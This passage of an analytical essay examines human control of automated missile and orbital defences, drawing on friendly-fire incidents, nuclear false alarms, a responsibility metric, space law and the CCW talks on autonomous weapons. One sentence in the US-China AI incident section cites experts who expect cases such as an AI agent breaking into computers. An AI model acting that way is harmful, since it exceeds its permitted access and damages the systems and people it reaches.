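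Hawley identified earlier causes. Tests had shown that Patriot's software misclassified some tracks, but the crews' training did not cover this. They practised fixed drills in a culture that favoured "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army had also spent 12 years training Patriot officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that officials admitted in a briefing that some of the officers' skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in the war, recalled in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that its screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist.

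The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators. SpaceNews summarized the board's conclusion as Patriot having too much autonomy. Hawley agreed that soldiers should make the final decision, but he didn't consider them in control if they simply accepted the machine's recommendation. He noted that the crew's job had changed over 25 years from operating the weapon to supervising it, but nobody had redesigned the training to match. Crews of an orbital defence would be supervisors from the first day, and no earlier generation of operators would have done the work by hand.

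### USS Gettysburg and the cases since

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet just after its crew had ejected. The other passed within two plane lengths of a second jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third but did not fire on it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had misidentified the jets as anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking the carrier group that night.

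Equipment failures had left the Gettysburg's crew with a poor picture of what was around them. Link 16, the network that shares positions among ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF had been failing for weeks, but that the people on watch didn't know it was down. Aegis software caused part of the IFF trouble and affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

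Investigators called the captain's decision to fire wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and the Navy relieved him of command. The investigators also found that the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. A person did make the decision to fire, but he relied on the same faulty information as the weapon, and his crew failed to correct him. Human approval adds little protection unless the person has another source of information and uses it.

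The events after the shot are more worrying for a defence that depends on a veto. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer running the carrier group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. In the earlier North Korean example, a supervisor would have at most two minutes to stop an interceptor. A crew watching one rocket in peacetime might do better than the Gettysburg's watch, which was dealing with real missiles and drones, but it would need to rehearse the order to stop as often as the order to fire.

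Human pilots, rather than automated defences, may have caused two recent friendly-fire incidents. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected, which would make the error a pilot's. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the United States lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026, apparently to another American fighter. Because human pilots also shoot down friendly aircraft, a count of friendly-fire incidents is weak evidence about automation without a comparison of how often pilots and automated systems would err in the same conditions.

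### USS Vincennes and Tower 22

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and he fired about seven minutes after takeoff. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

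A program that fired only at descending aircraft would not have fired on Flight 655, which was climbing. Supporters of automation can fairly cite the case, since the crew thought the aircraft was descending although the ship's system had the correct altitude data. However, the displays contributed to the error, because operators had to compare successive altitude figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing, which is easy to get wrong in a battle. An arrow showing climb or descent might have helped the crew as much as automation would have.

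On 28 January 2024 a drone attack killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. At 5.31 a.m. the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and its camera were following a friendly drone as it came in to land, and neither a person nor an automated system assessed the object. The attack drone exploded in the living quarters about four minutes later. The Washington Post (2025) based this account on the Army's investigation, parts of which it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

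Earlier accounts differed. Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston (2024), in *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan*, cited officials who thought troops had mistaken the drone for their own. Horton, Nakashima and Oakford, in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, reported an initial military assessment suggesting troops had probably never detected it. The investigation found that the radar did detect the drone, but troops said they had seen only objects they took for birds or thought too distant to matter.

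Tower 22, which Gopalaswamy and Dant treat as a precedent for Golden Dome, had no interceptors to fire. Four months earlier, Army commanders had refused the base's request for a system that could shoot down drones, and it had only electronic equipment for disabling them or throwing them off course. The watch team could still have ordered everyone to take cover, and a false alarm would have done little harm. An enlisted leader was in charge, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew had also been working 12-hour shifts, which the Army later cut to eight. Orbital defence crews would spend far longer waiting for something to happen, so who is on duty and how tired they are may matter as much as the software.

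### Automation bias and the operator's share of the outcome

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Hawley uses the Patriot crews of 2003 to show how people stop monitoring properly and adopt the machine's recommendation without thinking about it. On the Gettysburg, people assumed that Link 16 and IFF were working, so the lack of a friendly signal made a jet look like an enemy. The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake by overlooking correct data from a machine.

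Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, as they mostly did what they had been trained to do. Crews learn to agree with a system that has been right 99 times, and agreeing is also the quickest response.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much an operator contributes. Let *Y* be the machine's classification of an object, as a target or as harmless, and *Z* the final outcome, whether the system engages it. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who already knows *Y*:

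Responsibility = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The result is 0 if the machine's output fully determines what happens and 1 if the output is unrelated to what happens.

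Suppose the machine classifies half of all objects as targets. The operator approves engaging 98 per cent of these and never fires at the other half. The system then engages 49 per cent of all objects, so *H*(*Z*) = 0.9997 bits. Someone who knows the machine's classification can be certain that the system will not engage an object classified as harmless. For an object classified as a target, the probability of engagement is 0.98, so the uncertainty is 0.141 bits. The average uncertainty over all objects is 0.071 bits. Dividing this by *H*(*Z*) gives the operator's responsibility, which is about 7 per cent.

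An orbital defence would classify very few objects as targets. If it flagged one in a thousand and the operator behaved in the same way, the operator's responsibility would fall to about 1 per cent, because almost all the uncertainty would be about whether the machine raised an alarm.

| Share of engagements the operator approves | Responsibility if half of objects are called targets | Responsibility if one in 1,000 is called a target |
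| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 7% | 1% |
| 75% | 42% | 9% |
| 50% | 62% | 16% |

The last row shows that the formula measures an operator's influence on the outcome but not whether that influence does any good. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would approve about half the engagements and get the highest score in the table. An operator who approves 98 per cent may be inattentive, or may be refusing exactly the two engagements in a hundred that the machine got wrong. An inspector would have to compare the refusals with the machine's errors to tell which.

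A low score isn't necessarily a fault, either. Douer and Meyer note that a rational operator should be more willing to approve a target when the machine is reliable. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading by itself, since the human's share can be small even when the human has the final word. They also borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame when a system fails, though they may have had little chance to prevent the failure.

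Their model leaves out time. It treats approval and veto alike because an operator who can always make a considered choice will reach the same outcome with either. An operator who has no time to choose will do nothing, so a system that needs approval will hold its fire, while one that needs only the absence of a veto will fire. In the second case, the machine's output would determine the outcome, and the operator's responsibility would be zero however much authority the rules gave them.

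### False alarms of nuclear attack

In the early hours of 9 November 1979 (at 3 a.m., according to UPI (2019)), screens at NORAD showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. A technician had put a training tape that simulated a large attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the data on to other commands, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. They contacted the radar sites, which had detected no attack, and established in about six minutes that the alarm was false.

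The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing of an overworked computer system. It also tells the story that a phone call about the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Notes by his military assistant, William Odom, have since cast doubt on whether that call took place in 1979.

Test data caused another alarm in March 1980, during trials of a radar not yet in service. The computers classified one simulated target as real, and NORAD convened a conference about a minute after the test tape started, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

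On 3 June 1980 the screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* reports that bomber crews began to man their aircraft, and that operators recognised the mistake because the numbers were strange. A 46-cent computer chip had failed, according to The New York Times' *Causes of False Missile Alerts*. Three days later the computers produced almost the same warning. Officers did not raise it to the same level of conference, but some bomber crews still started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

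The best-known Soviet case occurred on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflected from high clouds caused warning satellites to report one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. He later recalled deciding within about five minutes. Soviet ground radars then detected no missiles, which confirmed his guess.

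In January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, it looked like an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile* reports that the scientists had notified Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. Civilian rockets carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, so a launch notice is the nearest substitute, and it works only if it reaches the people or software monitoring the radar.

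President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's entire flight, which took about 20 minutes. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) disputes this, since several sources indicate that officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that it was "not a full strategic alert", according to the Nuclear Museum. The view that the incident was less dangerous seems better supported, though Yeltsin's account suggests that the alarm reached him.

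In 1979 and 1983, people could check the warnings against ground radars, a different kind of sensor. A boost-phase defence could seldom wait for a radar check, because a missile launched deep inside a continent stays below the horizon of distant radars while its engines burn. Other satellites would have to provide the check within seconds. Petrov's five minutes are longer than the entire boost phase of most current missiles.

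Some of these faults would have led an automatic orbital defence to fire, with varying results. The false data of 1979 would have sent centrally controlled interceptors towards missiles that did not exist, using up part of the defence and alarming Moscow but hitting nothing. Interceptors that relied on their own sensors, like Brilliant Pebbles, would not have responded to the false data, though reflected sunlight like that of 1983 might have triggered many of them at once. A defence covering the Norwegian Sea in 1995 could have destroyed the research rocket.

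### A wrong interception and a wrong retaliation

The warning centres' record is sometimes used to argue that people must approve every interception. But officers there were guarding against a mistaken nuclear launch, which is a far worse error than a mistaken interception. A simple rule shows how much this changes the evidence that a defender should demand. Let *L* be the loss that acting would prevent if the attack is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a real attack is higher than

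*C* / (*C* + *L*)

If stopping a warhead would prevent a loss of 99 units and destroying a harmless rocket would cause a loss of 1, an interceptor should fire when the chance of a real attack is above 1 per cent. The figures might be reversed for a nuclear reply, because launching before the enemy's warheads arrive saves only some missiles that would otherwise be lost in their silos, not the cities under attack, and a country with submarines can still retaliate later. If launching early against a real attack prevents a loss of 1 unit and starting a nuclear war by mistake causes a loss of 99, the government should be 99 per cent certain that the attack is real before it launches. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a sensible government might automate its interceptors and still keep its nuclear missiles under strict human control.

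The gap narrows if a wrong interception could lead to a nuclear war. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rocket's owner mistakes the interception for the start of an attack and replies with nuclear weapons, causing 10,000 units of harm. That adds 100 units to the expected harm of a wrong interception, so the defence should now wait until it is about 50 per cent sure that the rocket is an attack. In a crisis, the risk of a nuclear reply goes up, but so does the chance that an unexplained rocket really is an attack. General Guetlein's plan for more automation as the threat accelerates accounts for the higher chance of a real attack, but he has not publicly explained how it would deal with the higher risk of a nuclear reply.

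## The Outer Space Treaty and other agreements that assume time to consult

If an automated defence struck a Russian or Chinese rocket by mistake, the risk of a nuclear reply would depend partly on how quickly the two governments involved could talk. The broadest agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit and requires states to consult before some harmful activities. It has no rule on whether a person must decide to fire, so automatic engagement is not unlawful in itself. In 2021 China's space station moved twice to avoid American Starlink satellites. The Chinese and American governments apparently had hours to consult beforehand, but there is no sign that they did.

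### What Article IV keeps out of orbit

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* describes the Outer Space Treaty as the second of the "nonarmament" treaties, which aim to keep weapons out of a place before anyone has put them there. In Article IV, states promise not to place in orbit "nuclear weapons or any other kinds of weapons of mass destruction" (United Nations, 2002). That category does not include interceptors that work by collision, lasers or jammers. Article IV bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres only on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

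An automatic engagement with a conventional weapon does not breach Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, but placing an interceptor with a nuclear warhead in orbit would, even if a president approved every shot.

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega ask whether weapons guided by artificial intelligence fit the Outer Space Treaty's broader purpose of keeping space peaceful. Ricci Bitti (2025), in *From the Legal Vacuum to Autonomous ASAT (Anti-Satellite Weapons)*, argues that the lack of binding rules lets states develop anti-satellite weapons that operate outside direct human control. He is right that no article of the treaty forbids this, but "vacuum" is too strong a word, because some articles still limit how a state may use such weapons.

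### State responsibility and control

Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Ricci Bitti asks who is accountable when an algorithm makes a wrong decision in orbit. Between governments, the answer under Article VI is the state whose activity it was. The article does not help to identify the person at fault, which was never its purpose.

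Companies also need "authorization and continuing supervision" from their state, but Article VI does not specify how closely or how often the state must supervise them. "Continuing" probably means that the state must keep supervising a company after licensing it. If the United States hired a company to run armed bodyguard satellites that fired automatically, regular inspections and a power to order changes would most likely be enough, although one could argue that a government unable to stop a shot is not supervising it. The requirement does not apply to a government's own satellites, so a Space Force interceptor that fired automatically would not breach it.

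Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. "Control" here is better read as legal authority than as a working command link, because a state keeps jurisdiction over its satellite even after the satellite stops responding to commands. Automating a weapon therefore does not breach Article VIII, although using one might. A bodyguard satellite that seized a foreign craft would interfere with the other state's control of it, whether or not a person had ordered the seizure.

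### The duty to consult

Article IX requires states to act in space with "due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties". A state must also consult before starting a planned activity if it has reason to believe the activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful activities. A state that fears such interference from another's plans may ask for consultation. Article IX does not define harmful interference, set a notice period or require the other state's consent.

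Ormsbee (2025), in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law*, argues that the Article IX duty to consult assumes human decision times and fails when software changes a satellite's orbit in a split second. Ormsbee, who teaches law at the US Air Force Academy, also writes that Article IX binds companies. The text places the duty only on states, though it covers activities their nationals plan. The text does not state the assumption about time either, but Ormsbee's inference is reasonable because nobody can consult "before proceeding" with something that is over in seconds.

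The difficulty shrinks if the planned activity under Article IX is the deployment of the automatic system rather than each shot. A government knows years ahead that it will put interceptors in orbit with a rule for firing at rising rockets. If it has reason to believe that the system will sometimes fire at a civilian launcher, it should consult before switching the system on. A state that didn't consult could breach Article IX before any weapon had fired. The wording allows this reading, but governments don't seem to have adopted it, and militaries would be reluctant to explain their firing rules to adversaries.

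The duty to consult under Article IX protects only peaceful activities. A state does not have to consult before intercepting a missile attack, but a mistaken shot at a satellite launcher would interfere with the kind of activity the article protects. Military satellites are a harder case. The United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean non-aggressive, which covers its own reconnaissance satellites and, by the same logic, those of other states.

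Due regard is easier to apply to automatic fire because it does not depend on having time to consult. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega suggest interpreting it using air law and the law of the sea, which provide for signals and open communications to prevent collisions. They also suggest drawing on environmental law, which makes states responsible for damage outside their borders. A satellite in a crowded orbit that fired without warning at anything within 50 kilometres would be hard to reconcile with those principles, but one that fired only at an object about to hit it might comply. These are also inferences, and the law is unsettled even for weapons under full human control. Ormsbee finds it unclear whether anti-satellite missile tests count as harmful interference, though he thinks today's crowded orbits suggest that they do.

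### The Starlink encounters of 2021

China reported two encounters between its space station and Starlink satellites in *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2021). Between May and June 2021, Starlink-1095 descended from about 555 kilometres to about 382, close to the station's height of 390. The station moved to avoid it on 1 July. On 21 October the station moved again to avoid Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously, following a plan unknown to the Chinese operators.

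China cited Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers reporting dangers to astronauts, and Article VI, under which the United States is responsible for SpaceX, the owner of Starlink. It did not cite Article IX or ask for consultations. Article V requires states to report such dangers "immediately", but China sent its note on 3 December, five months after the first encounter.

The United States replied in *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022, adressée au Secrétaire général* (2022), from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. It said that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either case and so had sent no emergency warning. It also said that it knew of no attempt by China to contact the American military or SpaceX before the complaint, and that it preferred to handle such matters directly between the two governments. According to SpaceNews,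 China's foreign ministry said its officials had e-mailed the American side several times "after the incidents" and received no reply. Even by China's account, these e-mails came too late to count as prior consultation.

The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) includes an analysis of public orbital data by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, who estimated that the station moved about three and a half hours before the expected pass in July and almost 19 hours before the one in October. Ormsbee uses these encounters to illustrate how autonomous manoeuvres outpace consultation. If McDowell's times are right, they are poor evidence for that, because 19 hours is enough time for a phone call and three and a half hours probably is too.

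The July encounter shows another hazard of automation, which is that two spacecraft that dodge without telling each other can move into the same place. McDowell found that Starlink-1095 apparently made a small avoidance manoeuvre at around the same time as the station, with no sign that the operators had spoken. SpaceX told US regulators in August 2021 that its satellites could assess risks and plan avoidance manoeuvres without human input, while people kept an oversight role. Whether software initiated the July manoeuvre is not publicly known. Starlink-2305 does not appear to have dodged in the October encounter.

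The two governments also had no common standard for danger. McDowell predicted that Starlink-2305 would have passed within a kilometre of the Chinese station. NASA examines anything due to enter a box of 4 by 50 by 50 kilometres around the International Space Station, so the October pass called for attention by that standard. But the United States was judging the probability of a collision, which can be low even for a close pass if both orbits are known precisely. The Chinese operators did not know the satellite's next move, so they could not predict its path that precisely. China's foreign ministry later objected that the United States had no right to set the emergency threshold alone, according to DefenceTalk's *China hits back at US after satellite near misses*.

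Some of these gaps are easy to fill. In February 2022 China began publishing the station's orbit every day. Ormsbee proposes that satellites consult each other automatically, which makes sense for managing traffic. SpaceX satellites made tens of thousands of avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024, or more than a hundred a day, and diplomats could not discuss each one. Automatic consultation would help much less with an armed satellite, because its owner could program it to transmit a false course.

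### Fault when software made the choice

The Liability Convention of 1972 determines who pays when a space object causes damage. Under Article II, the launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage in space, Article III makes the launching state liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of "persons for whom it is responsible". The convention does not define fault.

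Because software is not a person, a claimant has to trace the damage to something people did, such as testing the program badly, setting its threshold too low or keeping it running after it began to fail. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega warn that artificial intelligence makes negligence harder to identify, even when the operator has tested and updated the system properly. In their example, faulty software steers a satellite away from debris and into a working satellite. The operator, the developer and the state that licensed the launch could each blame another, and an outsider might even have caused the fault by tampering with the program.

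Fault should be easier to show for a deliberate strike than in the debris case, where nobody wanted a collision. A state that orders an interceptor to destroy anything matching a description intends to destroy something. If the description also fits a civilian rocket, the state accepted that risk when it approved the rule. The state could reply that it took reasonable care, and the convention does not define how much care is enough. Ormsbee suggests a "reasonable person" standard and would also make the state liable for later damage from the debris.

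If an American interceptor mistakenly hit a Russian satellite launcher and the wreckage damaged a town in a third country, Article IV of the Liability Convention would make both states absolutely liable, and the third country could demand the full sum from either. The two states would then divide the cost according to fault, or equally if they could not establish how much each was at fault. Russia could end up paying half the damage from an attack on its own rocket. To avoid this, it would need to see why the American software fired, but nothing in the convention obliges the United States to hand over the code or the records.

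A state that jams a satellite may not owe compensation under the Liability Convention. The convention defines damage as death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, and arguably none of these has occurred if the satellite works again once the jamming stops. It is also unclear whether an ICBM counts as a space object, because the convention's definition includes launch vehicles but does not mention missiles that never enter orbit.

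The procedure is slow. A state has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. If another year passes without a settlement, either side can ask for a three-member commission, whose award is only a recommendation unless both have agreed to be bound. A government might accept this for a damaged satellite, but it is little use for calming a crisis.

### Self-defence fixed in advance

Article III of the Outer Space Treaty applies international law, including the UN Charter, to activities in space. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the defender to report its measures to the Security Council immediately. Customary law also requires the response to be necessary and proportionate.

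None of these rules requires a person to decide at the moment of firing. Armed forces have always given standing orders, and a sentry who shoots at an attacker under such orders does not act unlawfully merely because a general wrote them a year earlier. A state may therefore in principle fix its response in advance, but each shot must still meet the conditions for self-defence when the machine fires it.

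Those conditions are hard to write into a program. In 1841 the US secretary of state Daniel Webster described the need for anticipatory self-defence as "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The fast object in the earlier example, 100 seconds from hitting a satellite, nearly fits that description. The craft that takes 83 minutes to arrive does not, so an automatic counterattack on it would be hard to defend as necessary. Approaching a satellite is not alone an armed attack, and it is disputed whether jamming one could be.

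Many lawyers would treat a missile launched at another country as an attack even before it lands. But Lamb estimates that an orbital defence may fire at a rocket before anyone knows what it is. The shot would look like lawful self-defence if the launch turned out to be an attack, but the same shot under the same rule might be an unlawful use of force if the rocket was carrying a weather satellite.

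An honest mistake might not excuse a state that intercepts a harmless rocket. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, and held that necessity is an objective test that leaves the defender no discretion. Some lawyers would still excuse a reasonable mistake, and the court was not considering software. But the judgment gives a government good reason to call off an interceptor in flight if later data show that the rocket is harmless. The government cannot do so if the system cannot receive orders after launch.

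### Agreements to prevent war by accident

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires them to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, when either could create a risk of nuclear war. They are to send urgent messages mainly over the direct communications link, the hotline set up in 1963. The agreement has no expiry date, and Russia inherited it when the Soviet Union dissolved.

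The 1971 agreement requires notification of interference but does not prohibit it. If a Russian craft jammed an American early-warning satellite, Article 3 would require a message, but whether the jamming was lawful would depend on other law. Notifying the other side "immediately" means doing so as fast as officials can establish what has happened and write a message. That is too slow to stop a boost-phase interceptor, but it may be fast enough to prevent retaliation. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a government that believed it was under attack might have some minutes to read a message explaining that its rocket had been hit by mistake.

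The agreement would help only if somebody on the American side noticed the mistake and had the authority to report it. An automated defence could at least send an alert when it fired, before most officials knew. No such agreement binds China, whose rockets an American defence would also track.

Another protection lapsed when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Article X of the treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, as the ABM Treaty had done until 2002. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 still forbids such interference, but only with the systems that check limits on underground nuclear tests.

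Attacking a reconnaissance satellite in peacetime would still most likely violate the UN Charter. The expiry of New START matters more for milder measures, such as dazzling a camera or jamming a link, which may not count as a use of force. While New START was in force, officials drafting rules for an armed satellite had a clear limit to include, at least for satellites used to verify that treaty. They now have to rely on the Outer Space Treaty's requirement of due regard, which is much harder to turn into an instruction for a machine.

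### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The newest arrangement is a channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence, which the United States and China announced in September 2026. The presidents' summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two sides also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

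Nothing public shows that the channel covers military systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on 10 November as a way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not define "serious". Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect civilian cases, such as an AI agent breaking into computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, though the arrangement does not require this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.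 The Starlink dispute suggests that agreeing on the threshold will be the harder step.

Shortly before the summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed more explicit military safeguards in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang called for a dedicated military hotline because automated exchanges in cyberspace might escalate too fast for people to intervene. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

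In November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This covers weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. "Involved" could mean approving each shot or signing an order months earlier. Jiang had warned about this problem and wanted the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they could not use the same words for different levels of automation.

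Even a channel for AI incidents that covered the military might not apply to an orbital defence, because an interceptor can fire automatically under fixed rules that engineers would not call AI. If such an interceptor hit a Chinese rocket, officials in Washington might first have to decide whether they had agreed to report that kind of accident.

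## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive

An interceptor that fires under fixed rules might fall outside an agreement about AI, but it would probably count as an autonomous weapon under a definition that 128 states accepted in September 2026. These states belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. In November they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no upper limit on automation. Neither the CCW talks nor the directive settles whether a person who signs an order hours or months before a launch controls the shot that follows.

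### Two more years of talks

The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. Its members regulate particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one banning blinding lasers. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, spent three years drafting "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and adopted them on the night of 4 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States sought flexibility in the passages on human judgment.

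The elements then went to the members' five-yearly review conference, which ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, the experts have a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

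Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Both had set out their views at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The American delegate praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also wanted more time to deliberate, while China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

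Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama wanted to start negotiating. Campaigners did too, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a protocol within one year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate in August, and more than 95 in favour of a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that it "regrets" the outcome, as A News reports, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

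The two-year mandate is much closer to the American request than to the campaigners'. Supporters of a treaty could move to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots has named that route as an alternative. A treaty made there might influence many armies, but it would do little about weapons in orbit if the United States and Russia stayed out.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

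The Greek outlet InfoCom, drawing on AFP, reports that the definition covers one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention. Shortly before the group adopted it, In den Bosch explained for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, which was also generated automatically. Neither the designers' purpose nor the system's main function matters.

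On that reading, a Golden Dome interceptor with General Guetlein's adjustable automation would be an autonomous weapon even when its operators approved every shot, because it could also fire without them. This would be true whether or not it was built with machine learning.

In den Bosch also addressed orders that describe targets in advance. The definition apparently excludes weapons that engage a "specific group of targets". He explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined that group themselves, and gave a particular formation as an example. If people give the system only a category and it selects which objects in that category to strike, it is still an autonomous weapon.

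The earlier twelve-hour order to engage any ICBM from North Korea specifies only a category of target, so an interceptor acting on it is autonomous. Suppose instead that satellites are already tracking two hundred rising rockets and an officer orders the defence to engage those. The officer has arguably chosen a specific group of targets, and software that only assigns interceptors to them might fall outside the definition. The Pentagon draws nearly the same line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which probably made the definition easier for Washington to accept.

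A weapon that meets the definition is still lawful, but the paragraphs on human control apply to it. Their wording changed considerably before adoption. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". After the adoption, In den Bosch and the American delegate both spoke of "control" and "human judgment", in that order. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach the word "human" to both nouns, presumably because a machine can exercise control too. Other delegates continued to refer to human control, so the difference may prove small.

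The draft before the group on 1 September listed what control should involve. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) names four components:

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command"
- limits on the scale of use, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements
- an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
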